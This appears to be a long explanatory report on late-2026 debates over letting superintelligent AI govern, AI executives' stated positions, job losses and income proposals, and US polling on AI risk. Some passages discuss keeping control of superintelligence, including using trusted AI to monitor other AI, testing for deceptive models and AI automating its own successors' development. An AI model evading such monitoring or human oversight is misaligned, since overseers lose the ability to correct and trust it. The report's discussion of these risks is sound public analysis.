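Ball's August essay explains why it might. Rulers have always needed large numbers of people to serve as soldiers, staff offices and pay taxes, which gave those people bargaining power. If machines do the fighting and the paperwork, and data centers supply the revenue, a government can ignore its people. Ball is thinking of human rulers at least as much as of AI, but a ruling AI would need people's cooperation even less. Small risks also add up when a system rules permanently. If it had a 1% chance each year of going badly wrong, the chance of that happening within a century would be 63%. An elected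 government may fail more often, but voters can usually replace it within a few years.

Supporters of handing decisions to superintelligent AI can offer a trial period and a way to take the powers back. This would make the proposal much safer. People would then keep the final authority, at least formally, and the dispute would be about whether they could judge when to use it.

People can sometimes check the work of a mind superior to their own. Few people could have found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and Claude's ran to 17 million lines, too many for anyone to read comfortably. But it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. No program can check a budget or a peace treaty this way. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon can compare survival rates or ask another surgeon, but the only competent second opinion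 on a superintelligence's advice would come from another AI, which might have the same faults.

Human approval can also become a formality without anyone deciding to hand over control. A minister who receives 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each. After a few years of good results, she would have little reason to refuse any of them and might no longer know enough to explain a refusal. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears this loss of understanding more than killer robots. In remarks that Castro quotes, he says that in five to twenty years "all humans will just have no idea what is happening anymore" in finance, politics or science.

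### Appeals to religion

In May 2026, Pope Leo XIV published his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching. *Magnifica Humanitas* is about protecting the human person in the age of AI. On October 30, Catholic World News reported, Leo told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, and that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must remain under human oversight.

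The worry about AI personhood is practical as well as theological. If the law treated an AI as a person, a company whose system denied someone medical treatment could argue that the system was to blame. Ball, who writes for a secular audience, similarly wants a rule that high-stakes AI actions affecting bystanders must be traceable to a responsible person or a human-controlled organization.

Leo's list of decisions conflicts with Amodei's remarks more directly than anything Altman or Wang said. Amodei distinguishes governing from completing a task. Firing a weapon or choosing a treatment can be a task, but it is also a decision about life. On this view, an AI with an excellent record might advise the surgeon or the soldier, but a person would have to remain answerable for the result. How far Leo and Amodei disagree depends on what counts as oversight. A hospital that audits an AI's results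 every month oversees it in one sense, even if no doctor reviews the individual decisions.

Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, a Democrat who may run for president in 2028, made a more sweeping appeal in an Axios interview in the week of Mills's report. Citing the Book of Genesis, he said that God had entrusted the Earth to human beings, "not to robots, not to agents". Moore is extending the text, which describes human dominion over fish, birds and other animals. His argument still goes further than Altman's, because people might be entitled to give away authority that belongs to them, but not authority that God entrusted to them, even by a unanimous vote. Voters who do not share Moore's faith may still accept a version of this, in which each generation holds its institutions in trust for the next.

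### How much the executives agree

Calling the dispute a "clash" overstates the differences between the rivals' published positions. None of the executives who spoke in November defended government by AI, and Amodei and Altman rejected it in the same words.

| Executive | AI that governs society | AI that does people's tasks | Limits on development | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei (Anthropic) | "A terrible idea" | "Mixed" view; desirable in many cases | Possibly on AI that builds new AI | Constantin; Castro |
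| Altman (OpenAI) | A "terrible idea" | Keep building smarter AI, for science, medicine and security among other uses | On how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people | EconoTimes; OpenAI |
| Wang (Meta) | "We should not be okay with" it | Technology should give everyone more agency | Doubts people could control unconstrained self-improvement | Giella; IANS |

In August Ball wrote that people should keep their autonomy in using AI even if this sometimes reduces security and economic growth, and in November Amodei likewise refused to trade self-determination for "efficiency or security". Jan Leike, who left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2024, has also disavowed the silent consensus. The exception among the best-known executives is Elon Musk, who expects people to end up "like pet Labradors".

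The AI leaders in this dispute all have commercial reasons for what they say. Some told Mills privately that talk of handing decisions to AI was feeding a public backlash. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", saying they repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, who runs AI at Microsoft, agreed with his criticism of the slogans.

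OpenAI gave a more concrete answer on November 30 in *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Brockman describe human control as a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose "evolving limits" on that gap and would require developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) objects, in a piece also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, that the proposal amounts to "saying there are no limits".

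His suspicion has some basis, because a limit that evolves can always rise. Downes notes that OpenAI refers to perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, as a standard for measuring progress. A score of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, and a lower score is better. Perplexity can track how fast models improve, but a regulator would still have to work out which score makes a system too capable for people to control. Even so, requiring developers to prove safeguards at each threshold would meaningfully constrain them if someone else judged the proof.

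The executives have not agreed on where a task ends and governing begins, and AI research will be the first test of that line. Amodei's list of tasks includes writing software, which is most of the work of building the next Claude. Anthropic disclosed in its filing for the share sale that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September and that each version speeds up work on the next. Amodei does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive models entirely on its own, but he did not say how much human involvement would be enough. This matters beyond software because whoever designs the next model influences every decision that people later leave to it. Apollo Research, a group that tests AI for deceptive behavior, wants governments to require companies to report how much of their AI research they have automated.

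A deeper disagreement is over whether anyone can keep control of a superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, thinks people could use trustworthy AI to monitor the rest, as long as the trustworthy systems stay ahead. He concedes that this will fail on the present course. According to Mowshowitz, it would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Barak does not know a good way to set one. Mowshowitz thinks every company is in the same position, with leaders who know that people do not want a handover but who have no workable alternative. The only alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligence, which is what the campaigners demand. OpenAI, in its statement, calls it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

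## Work, income and the fear of becoming economically useless

Even if humans keep control of AI, they could still lose their livelihoods to it. Some developers say this economic obsolescence would end poverty, while others say it would bring a wave of unemployment that governments should prepare for now.

### What Musk and Amodei predicted

Musk has predicted income without work for ten years, and the income he promises has grown. *Meet Elon Musk's AI version of universal basic income* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in 2016 he saw "a pretty good chance" of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whatever they earn. By November 2023 he was promising a "universal high income" instead. Fox Business' *Elon Musk expects AI will replace all human jobs* reports that he told Britain's prime minister that month, "there will come a point where no job is needed."

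Musk made his 80% estimate at a technology conference in Paris in May 2024. Pringle (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts jobs will become ‘kinda like a hobby’*, quotes him as saying, "In a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job." He called this scenario "probably 80% likely" and said that everyone in it would have all the goods and services they wanted. He gave no date, and Kelly (2024), in *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs*, notes that he did not explain what a universal high income would look like. He described the other 20% as a future in which "we're in deep trouble", not one in which people keep their jobs. The Star later dated the remark to May 2025, and its direct quotation from Musk is much closer to Fox Business's paraphrase than to his actual words.

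Amodei's warning has a more definite timeline. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports his estimate that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% within one to five years. American unemployment was then 4.2% of a labor force of about 170 million, so even the lower figure would put roughly ten million more people out of work. In June 2026, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失* (IT之家, 2026), he added that large, lasting job losses might be inherent in a technology that copies human thinking so broadly. Three months later, Anthropic outlined three possible levels of disruption to the American job market, described in *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026).

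| Speaker and date | Prediction | By when | Position in late 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk, May 2024 | Nobody has a job and everyone has a high income (80% likely) | No date | Impossible to check | Pringle |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go; unemployment could reach 10 to 20% | Between May 2026 and May 2030 | Neither has happened, but most of the period remains | Axios |
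| Anthropic, September 2026 | One in five white-collar jobs could go | About 2030 | Too early to judge | Jassem |
| Musk, December 2026 | "Universal epic income" | 2031 to 2036 | No plan to pay for it; Tesla began early production of its robots in October | Gioino |

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued in July 2026 that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. Fortune (2026) presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, but McCrory was describing the past and Amodei was predicting the future, so both could be right. Amodei's forecast is hard to refute before 2030 because he gave a range of one to five years and said only what AI "could" do.

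### Why income without work worries people

Someone who cleans offices at night, or who cares for a sick parent without pay, might gladly accept a good income without a job. Others ask how they would get that income. Musk told reporters at the White House on September 29 that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than he gets. "Not if they haven't got a job," one reporter called back. Musk replied that jobs have always changed (Stanciuc, 2026, *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare*). Many Americans get health insurance through an employer, and 26.7 million had no health insurance last year.

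A high income for everyone would need a much larger economy than today's. Paying $60,000 a year to each of about 270 million American adults would cost roughly $16 trillion, more than half of what the country produced in 2025. Robots might produce enough to make this affordable, but governments would still have to tax their owners. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes Amodei's proposal to finance long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the tax on capital gains. He would do this only if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor. Before that, he favors wage insurance for people who have to accept lower pay, and tax breaks for companies that keep their staff.

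On a December 6 podcast, host Tim Pool asked Elon Musk where the average person would get the money to buy what robots make. Musk said that people could rent robots, so they would not need capital. An Uber driver, for example, could run 20 self-driving cars and earn 20 times as much. But if all 1,000 drivers in a city did this, they would put 20,000 cars on the road. If passengers took no more rides than before, 50 drivers could serve them all and the other 950 would need another income. The company that owned the cars could also raise the rent until the remaining drivers kept very little.

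People who live on payments depend on whoever sets the amount. Alaska invests oil revenue in a public fund and has paid its residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016, when oil prices were low, the governor cut the dividend roughly in half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could not strike for a larger dividend, because they did no work in return for it, but they could still vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised to increase it.

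Altman now doubts that fixed cash payments would be enough on their own. Knight reports that Altman prefers public wealth funds or "universal basic compute", which would give citizens a stake in what AI produces. But public ownership of Alaska's fund did not protect its dividend. Amodei's idea of a capital account for every citizen might protect people better, since a government usually finds it harder to take property from individuals than to reduce a payment.

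Money would not remove differences in status either. Musk says that the gap between rich and poor will stop mattering, and points out that he cannot buy a better phone than anyone else. That is true of phones, which factories can make by the billion, but not of a house on a particular beach or a place at the most sought-after school. People without earnings might have no way to improve their chances of getting either.

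Musk himself asked in Paris whether life has meaning if machines "can do everything better than you". In The Week's *The god in the machine*, the computer scientist Louis Rosenberg asks how relying on such a machine could not feel demoralizing. The evidence from people without work is mixed. After the textile mill in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930, sociologists found that the unemployed borrowed far fewer library books, although they had much more time to read. But they were also poor and had not chosen to stop working. Many retired people with decent pensions live contentedly without a job, which suggests that security and choice matter as well as work.

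### Politicians on the left and right

Politicians from both major American parties took up Amodei's warning. Steve Bannon said in May 2025 that nobody was taking the threat to entry-level jobs for people under 30 seriously enough, and that he expected it to become a major issue in the 2028 presidential election.

That October, Senator Sanders's committee staff published a report estimating that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff had asked ChatGPT how much of each occupation's work machines could do. The estimate is weak evidence because a chatbot's guess about tasks leaves out what automation costs, what the law allows and what new work might appear. Sanders's remedies include a tax on large companies that replace workers with machines and a 32-hour week with no loss of pay. Five people working 32 hours do the work of four working 40,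 so a shorter week can spread the remaining work among more people, but it would not help if employers needed hardly anyone.

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. The bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and to report vacancies they had decided not to fill. In announcing it, Hawley cited forecasts of 10 to 20% unemployment, the range Amodei had given.

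Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, founded RAISE US, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 with more than $500 million. It tests training programs and incentives to keep people working, starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. In *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), Raimondo speaks of unemployment that "could destabilize our country and our democracy". She chose to work with states and employers, and *Former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Says Federal Government Unlikely To Respond Effectively* (The Harvard Crimson, 2026) reports that she has "almost no confidence" in Washington's ability to deal with the problem.

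The main disagreement is whether governments should replace lost wages or prevent job losses. Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, wants full employment to come first. He would spend revenue from AI on jobs in caregiving, education and public services, partly because workers with several job offers can demand better pay. Robert Reich, a former labor secretary, suggests a wealth tax to fund childcare, elder care and healthcare. Both proposals would pay people to do work that an AI might one day do more cheaply, and both assume the public would still value having a person do it.

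### Will new jobs appear?

Fortune (2025) placed Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Amodei at opposite ends of the debate, with Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, in between. Huang expects every job to change, but thinks higher productivity destroys jobs only if companies run out of new things to do. His view has some historical support. The economist John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930 that people would need to work only 15 hours a week within a century. Incomes grew about as much as Keynes had expected, but most people used the gains to buy more and kept working.

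Studies of today's AI also tend to predict that jobs will change rather than disappear. In 2025, the International Labour Organization found that one worker in four has an occupation with some exposure to generative AI, and judged that jobs were more likely to be transformed than replaced (cited in Greathouse, 2026, *AI is breaking the career ladder. We need a career lattice*). *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), a study by the consultancy McKinsey, estimates that the United States could create more jobs in the next decade than automation replaces.

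The McKinsey study also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only one in seven could do so with little or no retraining. Most of the shrinking jobs are in the lowest-paid 40% of the workforce, while most of the growing ones are in the highest-paid 40%. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential. If RAISE US spent its whole $500 million on those 11 million workers, each would get about $45.

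These studies do not assume superintelligence, and superintelligence would weaken the historical argument. When machines took over farm work, people moved into work that machines could not do, but a superintelligence could do the new jobs as well. People might still keep some work while computing power was scarce. If an hour on a chip could produce drug research worth $100 or bookkeeping worth $20, the chip's owner would choose the research and might pay a person to keep the books. But that person could not charge more than the AI's price for the same work. As chips became plentiful, that price might fall to $5 a day, and the bookkeeper's wage would fall with it. Everyone could therefore have a job and still not earn enough to live on.

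### The missing white-collar jobs

The most prominent recent evidence concerns people who were not hired. In November 2026, RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, reported that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its earlier growth would predict. The researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth trend to the present, which gives about 33.4 million jobs. The actual number is about 31.9 million, or 4.5% less (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, so the other 800,000 are jobs that the trend would have added above the April 2023 level.

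The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This is compatible with McCrory's finding on unemployment, because people who never get an office job may take a different kind of job, stay in education or stop looking. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period.

The size of the gap depends on which years are used to set the trend. The period from 2005 to 2019 includes the deep recession after the 2008 financial crisis, which lowers the trend. Between 2010 and 2019, the main white-collar industries added an average of 569,000 jobs a year, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). At that pace, they would have gained about two million jobs in the three and a half years after April 2023. Since they actually lost 700,000, the gap would be 2.7 million, almost twice the published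 figure.

Neither figure for the gap shows what caused it. White-collar employment peaked in November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT, but hardly any company can have stopped hiring within weeks because of a new chatbot. The Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March of that year, and many companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. The researchers name both as possible causes. Encoura reports that LinkedIn also attributes slow hiring more to economic uncertainty and monetary policy than to AI.

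The affected industries kept increasing their output while employing fewer people. Automation would produce this pattern, but a company that had hired too many people in 2021 could also produce more with a smaller staff. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026) lists the correction of overhiring, streamlining and automation together, without showing how much each contributed.

Comparing industries comes closer to isolating AI's effect. In industries where AI use is widespread, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3 to 8% below its average since 2021 (a 20% share, for example, would have fallen to between 18.4 and 19.4%). In the economy as a whole, the share barely changed. The drop is small, and technology companies, which use AI heavily, hired unusually many people in 2021 and 2022, which may distort the comparison. *Young workers were sold the idea that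 AI would let anyone do* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that postings for entry-level software developers fell 27% in four years while senior developers' pay jumped, but the same problem affects this finding.

Researchers can rule out more of these explanations by comparing workers within the same company, who are affected by the same interest rates and past overhiring. Erik Brynjolfsson and two colleagues at Stanford did this with payroll records in 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed occupations. This is better evidence that AI is reducing opportunities for beginners, though it doesn't show how many of the 1.5 million missing jobs are due to AI.

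The November report's sponsors have competing interests in its findings. RAISE US exists to help workers whom AI displaces, so evidence of large job losses strengthens its case for funding. Its partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation, some of which sell the technology that would be causing those losses.

The Hawley and Warner bill would supply some of the missing data by requiring employers to count the vacancies they left unfilled because of AI. It would not count the jobs that growing companies never created, which make up much of the shortfall. Employers would also be reporting on themselves, and an executive explaining job cuts to investors may prefer to attribute them to AI rather than admit having hired too many people.

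## What opinion polls show and what they cannot show

In the month after Jacob Coxon resigned, at least four polling organizations asked Americans about AI. Most people said they worried about the technology, wanted companies to develop it more slowly and did not trust the executives in charge. But the polls differ widely on how many people think AI will destroy humanity. Much of the worry also began before the September warnings.

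### Four polls in a month

Public First, a London firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). These add up to 63%, which news reports rounded to about two-thirds. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that another 22% saw a very small risk or none. That headline exaggerates, because people who call the risk moderate may not be terrified.

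Public First also asked whether AI leaders who warn of extinction mean it. About half of respondents thought they did, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

In a CBS News poll published on September 18, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it (*Will AI harm humans*, 2026). They were hopeful about AI's effect on science and worried about its effect on jobs.

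Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a longer survey released on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% had little or no concern. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Some of the 73% may therefore have been thinking of a terrorist using a capable chatbot rather than a machine that escapes human control.

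In the same survey, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. This is compatible with Politico's finding about sincerity, because a person can believe that an executive honestly fears a technology and still not trust that executive to build it.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Of these, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is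 developing too fast*).

The AP-NORC poll had a larger sample than Politico's but also a larger margin of error, 2.9 points compared with 2.2. AP-NORC's margin accounts for weighting, which counts some people's answers more than others so that the sample matches the population. Politico's smaller margin does not make its poll more accurate, and neither margin accounts for the effects of question wording.

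### Concern and expectation

Two earlier polls asked more directly whether people expected a catastrophe. YouGov polled 1,770 adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, and 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, and only 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026).

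| Poll | View | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico, September 2026 | It is "almost certain" that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 17% | The Express Tribune |
| The Argument, May–June 2026 | AI is likely to make humanity extinct | 27% | Jain |
| Yahoo News, October 2025 | AI is somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity | 53% | SmarterArticles |
| Politico, September 2026 | There is at least a moderate risk that advanced AI will destroy humanity | 63% | The Express Tribune |
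| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

A campaigner citing the bottom row and a skeptic citing the top row would both be quoting a real poll. People can be very concerned about an outcome without expecting it to happen. Quinnipiac's question also asked only whether AI "could potentially" threaten survival, which is hard to rule out.

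Yahoo News and The Argument both asked about likelihood, but their results differ by 26 points, far more than sampling error can explain. Registered voters differ from adults in general, and people may choose "somewhat likely" when they only mean that they would not rule something out. The two totals do not show how much each of these factors contributed to the gap.

General unease about AI may also raise the figures. In March, 80% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about AI, in answer to a question that did not mention human survival. The share concerned about survival in September was only seven points lower. Some people may have used the question about extinction to say that they dislike AI.

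### Two questions about slowing down

The effect of wording is clearer in the polls on the pace of AI development, because Politico and Quinnipiac asked about nearly the same thing within a few weeks of each other. Politico gave people a choice between two positions, each with a reason attached, while Quinnipiac offered four positions.

| | Politico | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | AI is "good enough", so pause development to reduce risks: 48% | Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated: 30% |
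| Slow down | Not an option | 47% |
| Everything else | Continue, because advanced AI could bring significant benefits: 31%; neither: 21% | The other two options, or no opinion: 23% |

Suppose both samples held the same views, and everyone who chose "stop" in Quinnipiac's poll would also have chosen Politico's pause. Then the other 18 points of Politico's 48% came from people who would have answered Quinnipiac differently. Most of them probably wanted development to slow down, but Politico did not offer that option, so they had to choose between a pause, which went further than they wanted, and an answer that did not go far enough.

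Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, two American sociologists, measured this effect by giving randomly chosen halves of a sample the same question with and without a middle position. Their 1981 book on survey questions reports that offering the middle position typically raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 points. Random assignment makes their result more reliable than any comparison between Politico and Quinnipiac, whose questions differ in other ways too. Calling today's AI "good enough", for example, suggests that people would lose little from a pause. Quinnipiac's "stop" lasts until a condition is met, so it is closer to the prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence than to a temporary pause.

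In another Quinnipiac question, 86% said they would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But 77% of the same sample wanted companies to slow down or stop anyway, so many people may not have seen slower development as a drawback. International Business Times' *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026) reports a harder choice from the survey, between safety and staying at the forefront of AI innovation, in which 81% chose safety and 14% chose innovation. Neither question mentioned higher prices, lost jobs or a Chinese lead, so the answers can't show how much people would give up for safety.

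### Polls that campaigners pay for

Campaign groups commissioned some of the polls on prohibiting superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute from September 29 to October 5, 2025. The institute announced that 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until developers had proved it safe and controllable, or should never exist. That figure includes both people who would accept superintelligence on conditions and people who would refuse it on any terms. Yoshua Bengio and Johnnie Moore, who both signed the institute's Statement, differ in much the same way.

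Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) presents findings on benefits, risks and probabilities before those on governance and the "overall position". If the interviewers asked the questions in that order, people spent several minutes thinking about what could go wrong before giving a general opinion.

In January 2025, YouGov found that 60% of Britons favored outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. ControlAI, which campaigns for such laws, paid for the poll. YouGov, which also polls for clients with no position on AI, collected the answers, but a sponsor decides which questions to ask and which results to announce. An AI company could have asked the same people whether Britain should ban research that might cure cancer, and most would probably have said no.

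### Jobs and human control

Americans agree more about jobs than about extinction. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an earlier release with the same title as the September one, reports a telephone survey of 1,397 adults conducted from March 19 to 23. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, up from 56% in April 2025, and 7% expected it to increase them. White-collar and blue-collar workers gave almost identical answers. In an April Fox News poll, a smaller majority of voters, 56%, said AI hurts job creation, while 21% said it helps (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks*).

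Far fewer people feared for their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed adults were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21% a year earlier. People may be optimistic about themselves, but both answers could also be right. If AI eliminated one job in five, most workers would keep theirs. If employers mainly stop hiring, as the figures on missing white-collar jobs suggest, people who already have jobs are safer than those still looking. The youngest adults were the most pessimistic about opportunities.

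Quinnipiac also asked about letting AI make decisions. Eighty percent would not take a job in which an AI program supervised them, and 51% opposed letting the military use AI to select targets, with 36% in favor. In a question close to the argument for handover, Quinnipiac told people to assume that an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Only 3% would then rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% wanted only the human.

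The 14% gave up accuracy to keep a person in charge, a choice that people who argue for handover consider wrong. The 81% are harder to interpret because they could ask for a doctor as well as the AI without paying more, waiting longer or risking that the doctor would overrule a correct result. If the question had included any of those drawbacks, more people might have accepted the AI's reading alone.

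### Whether the September warnings changed minds

The best way to tell whether the warnings changed opinions is to compare answers to the same question from before and after. Quinnipiac has asked three times whether AI will do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives.

| | More harm | More good | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 44% | 38% | 18% |
| March 2026 | 55% | 34% | 11% |
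| September 2026 | 53% | 34% | 13% |

The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points. With samples of that size, a difference between two polls could easily be due to chance unless it is nearly five points or more, so the change from 55% to 53% means very little. The 11-point rise in the year before March is unlikely to be due to chance. People had therefore turned against AI well before Coxon's posts, partly because some who previously had no opinion formed a negative one.

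This comparison would miss some changes, however. A reader whom Coxon convinced might now expect AI to kill everyone by 2030 but still find it useful for writing emails, and so give the same answer about daily life as before. His warning should have more effect on opinions about the pace of AI development. In February 2026, 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). YouGov (2026) reported 71% in May. AP-NORC's figure from late September was 64%, close to Pew's and below YouGov's.

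These pollsters used different answer choices, which could hide a change in either direction. Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did, while 99% of AP-NORC's sample chose one of its three descriptions of the pace. Among people who gave Pew a definite answer, 75% thought AI was moving too quickly, ten points more than in AP-NORC's poll. Opinion may have softened, or unsure people may have picked "about right" when AP-NORC made them choose. Neither explanation suggests that the warnings caused a large increase in alarm.

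The extinction figures of 53% from Yahoo News in 2025 and 63% from Politico in 2026 are weak evidence of a rise, because "at least a moderate risk" is a much easier standard to meet than "somewhat likely", and The Argument's poll, taken between the two, found 27%. The warnings may still have mattered by making people think about the danger more often, or by convincing politicians that voters already worried about it.

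### Party, age and country

Fear of extinction is more bipartisan than support for a pause. In Politico's poll, 70% of people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, as did 60% of Trump voters. The two groups were equally likely to think it almost certain. A pause was favored by 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters. Landymore also reports that 40% of Trump voters and 28% of Harris voters wanted companies to keep building.

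The president called the danger a hoax on the second of the poll's three days, so many respondents had probably not yet heard him. The gap between the parties may have widened later. In YouGov's poll of May 29 to June 1, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In late September, AP-NORC found 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. The national average could have stayed stable while Democrats became more worried and Republicans followed Trump and became less worried. This explanation is plausible but uncertain, because the pollsters and their questions differ. Democrats were also already more worried in March, when 49% of them and 28% of Republicans told Quinnipiac they were very concerned about AI.

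Neither party has gained much from the issue. Labow reports that 23% of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people who identify with a party thought their own was better equipped to deal with AI.

Differences by age depend on the question. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. AP-NORC found that adults under 30 were also more worried than those over 60 about the speed of development. But YouGov, which divided its sample at 45, found that 28% of the younger group thought the pace was about right, compared with 18% of the older group. The pattern is clearer on jobs. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 81% of the youngest generation expected fewer job opportunities, compared with 57% of people born before 1946, few of whom still need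 a job.

Americans are unusually worried about AI by international standards. In spring 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited, compared with a median of 34% across the countries and 16% in South Korea. Pew's question does not measure fear of superintelligence, and neither does the survey that David Sacks cited to contrast China with the United States. For that survey, the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks. Its online sample in China was also more urban and better educated than the country's population.

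### Votes and priorities

People who told pollsters that they feared AI did not usually make it a voting priority. In The Argument's poll, 25% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as one of their two most important issues. Only 6% named it, and about a third of those, or about 2% of all registered voters, expected extinction. The others must have had different reasons for naming AI, such as jobs, children or electricity bills.

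The November 2026 elections gave a similar result. About four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). All other issues together accounted for the remaining three in ten. Shortly before the vote, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported an AP-NORC survey in which the economy and living costs ranked well ahead of AI.

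People who rank AI low as an issue may still sincerely fear it. Someone who cannot pay this month's rent may sensibly put the economy first and still want a treaty on superintelligence. A voter who trusts neither party on AI has little reason to vote on the issue. People can also use chatbots and still fear superintelligence, since Coxon himself considered today's AI safe to use.

Data centers mattered more to voters. Over half of midterm voters called them a major factor, though they were not the top issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The wording matters here too, because a voter can name several major factors but only one top issue. Large majorities opposed a data center in their own community, both nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were also opposed.

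On November 3, voters in ten states also decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) attributes the opposition to utility bills, water use and air pollution. These votes are firmer evidence than a poll because they had consequences, but they are less representative, since places that hold them usually have a project nearby and residents already organizing against it.

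Earlier polls had found similar motives. In a March Quinnipiac poll, Americans opposed a data center in their community by 65% to 24%. Of the opponents, 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the poll offered only those three reasons, so people who wanted to slow AI itself could not say so. PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026) reports that concern about AI's environmental impact had grown over the previous year, which also suggests that many opponents meant what they said about water and power.

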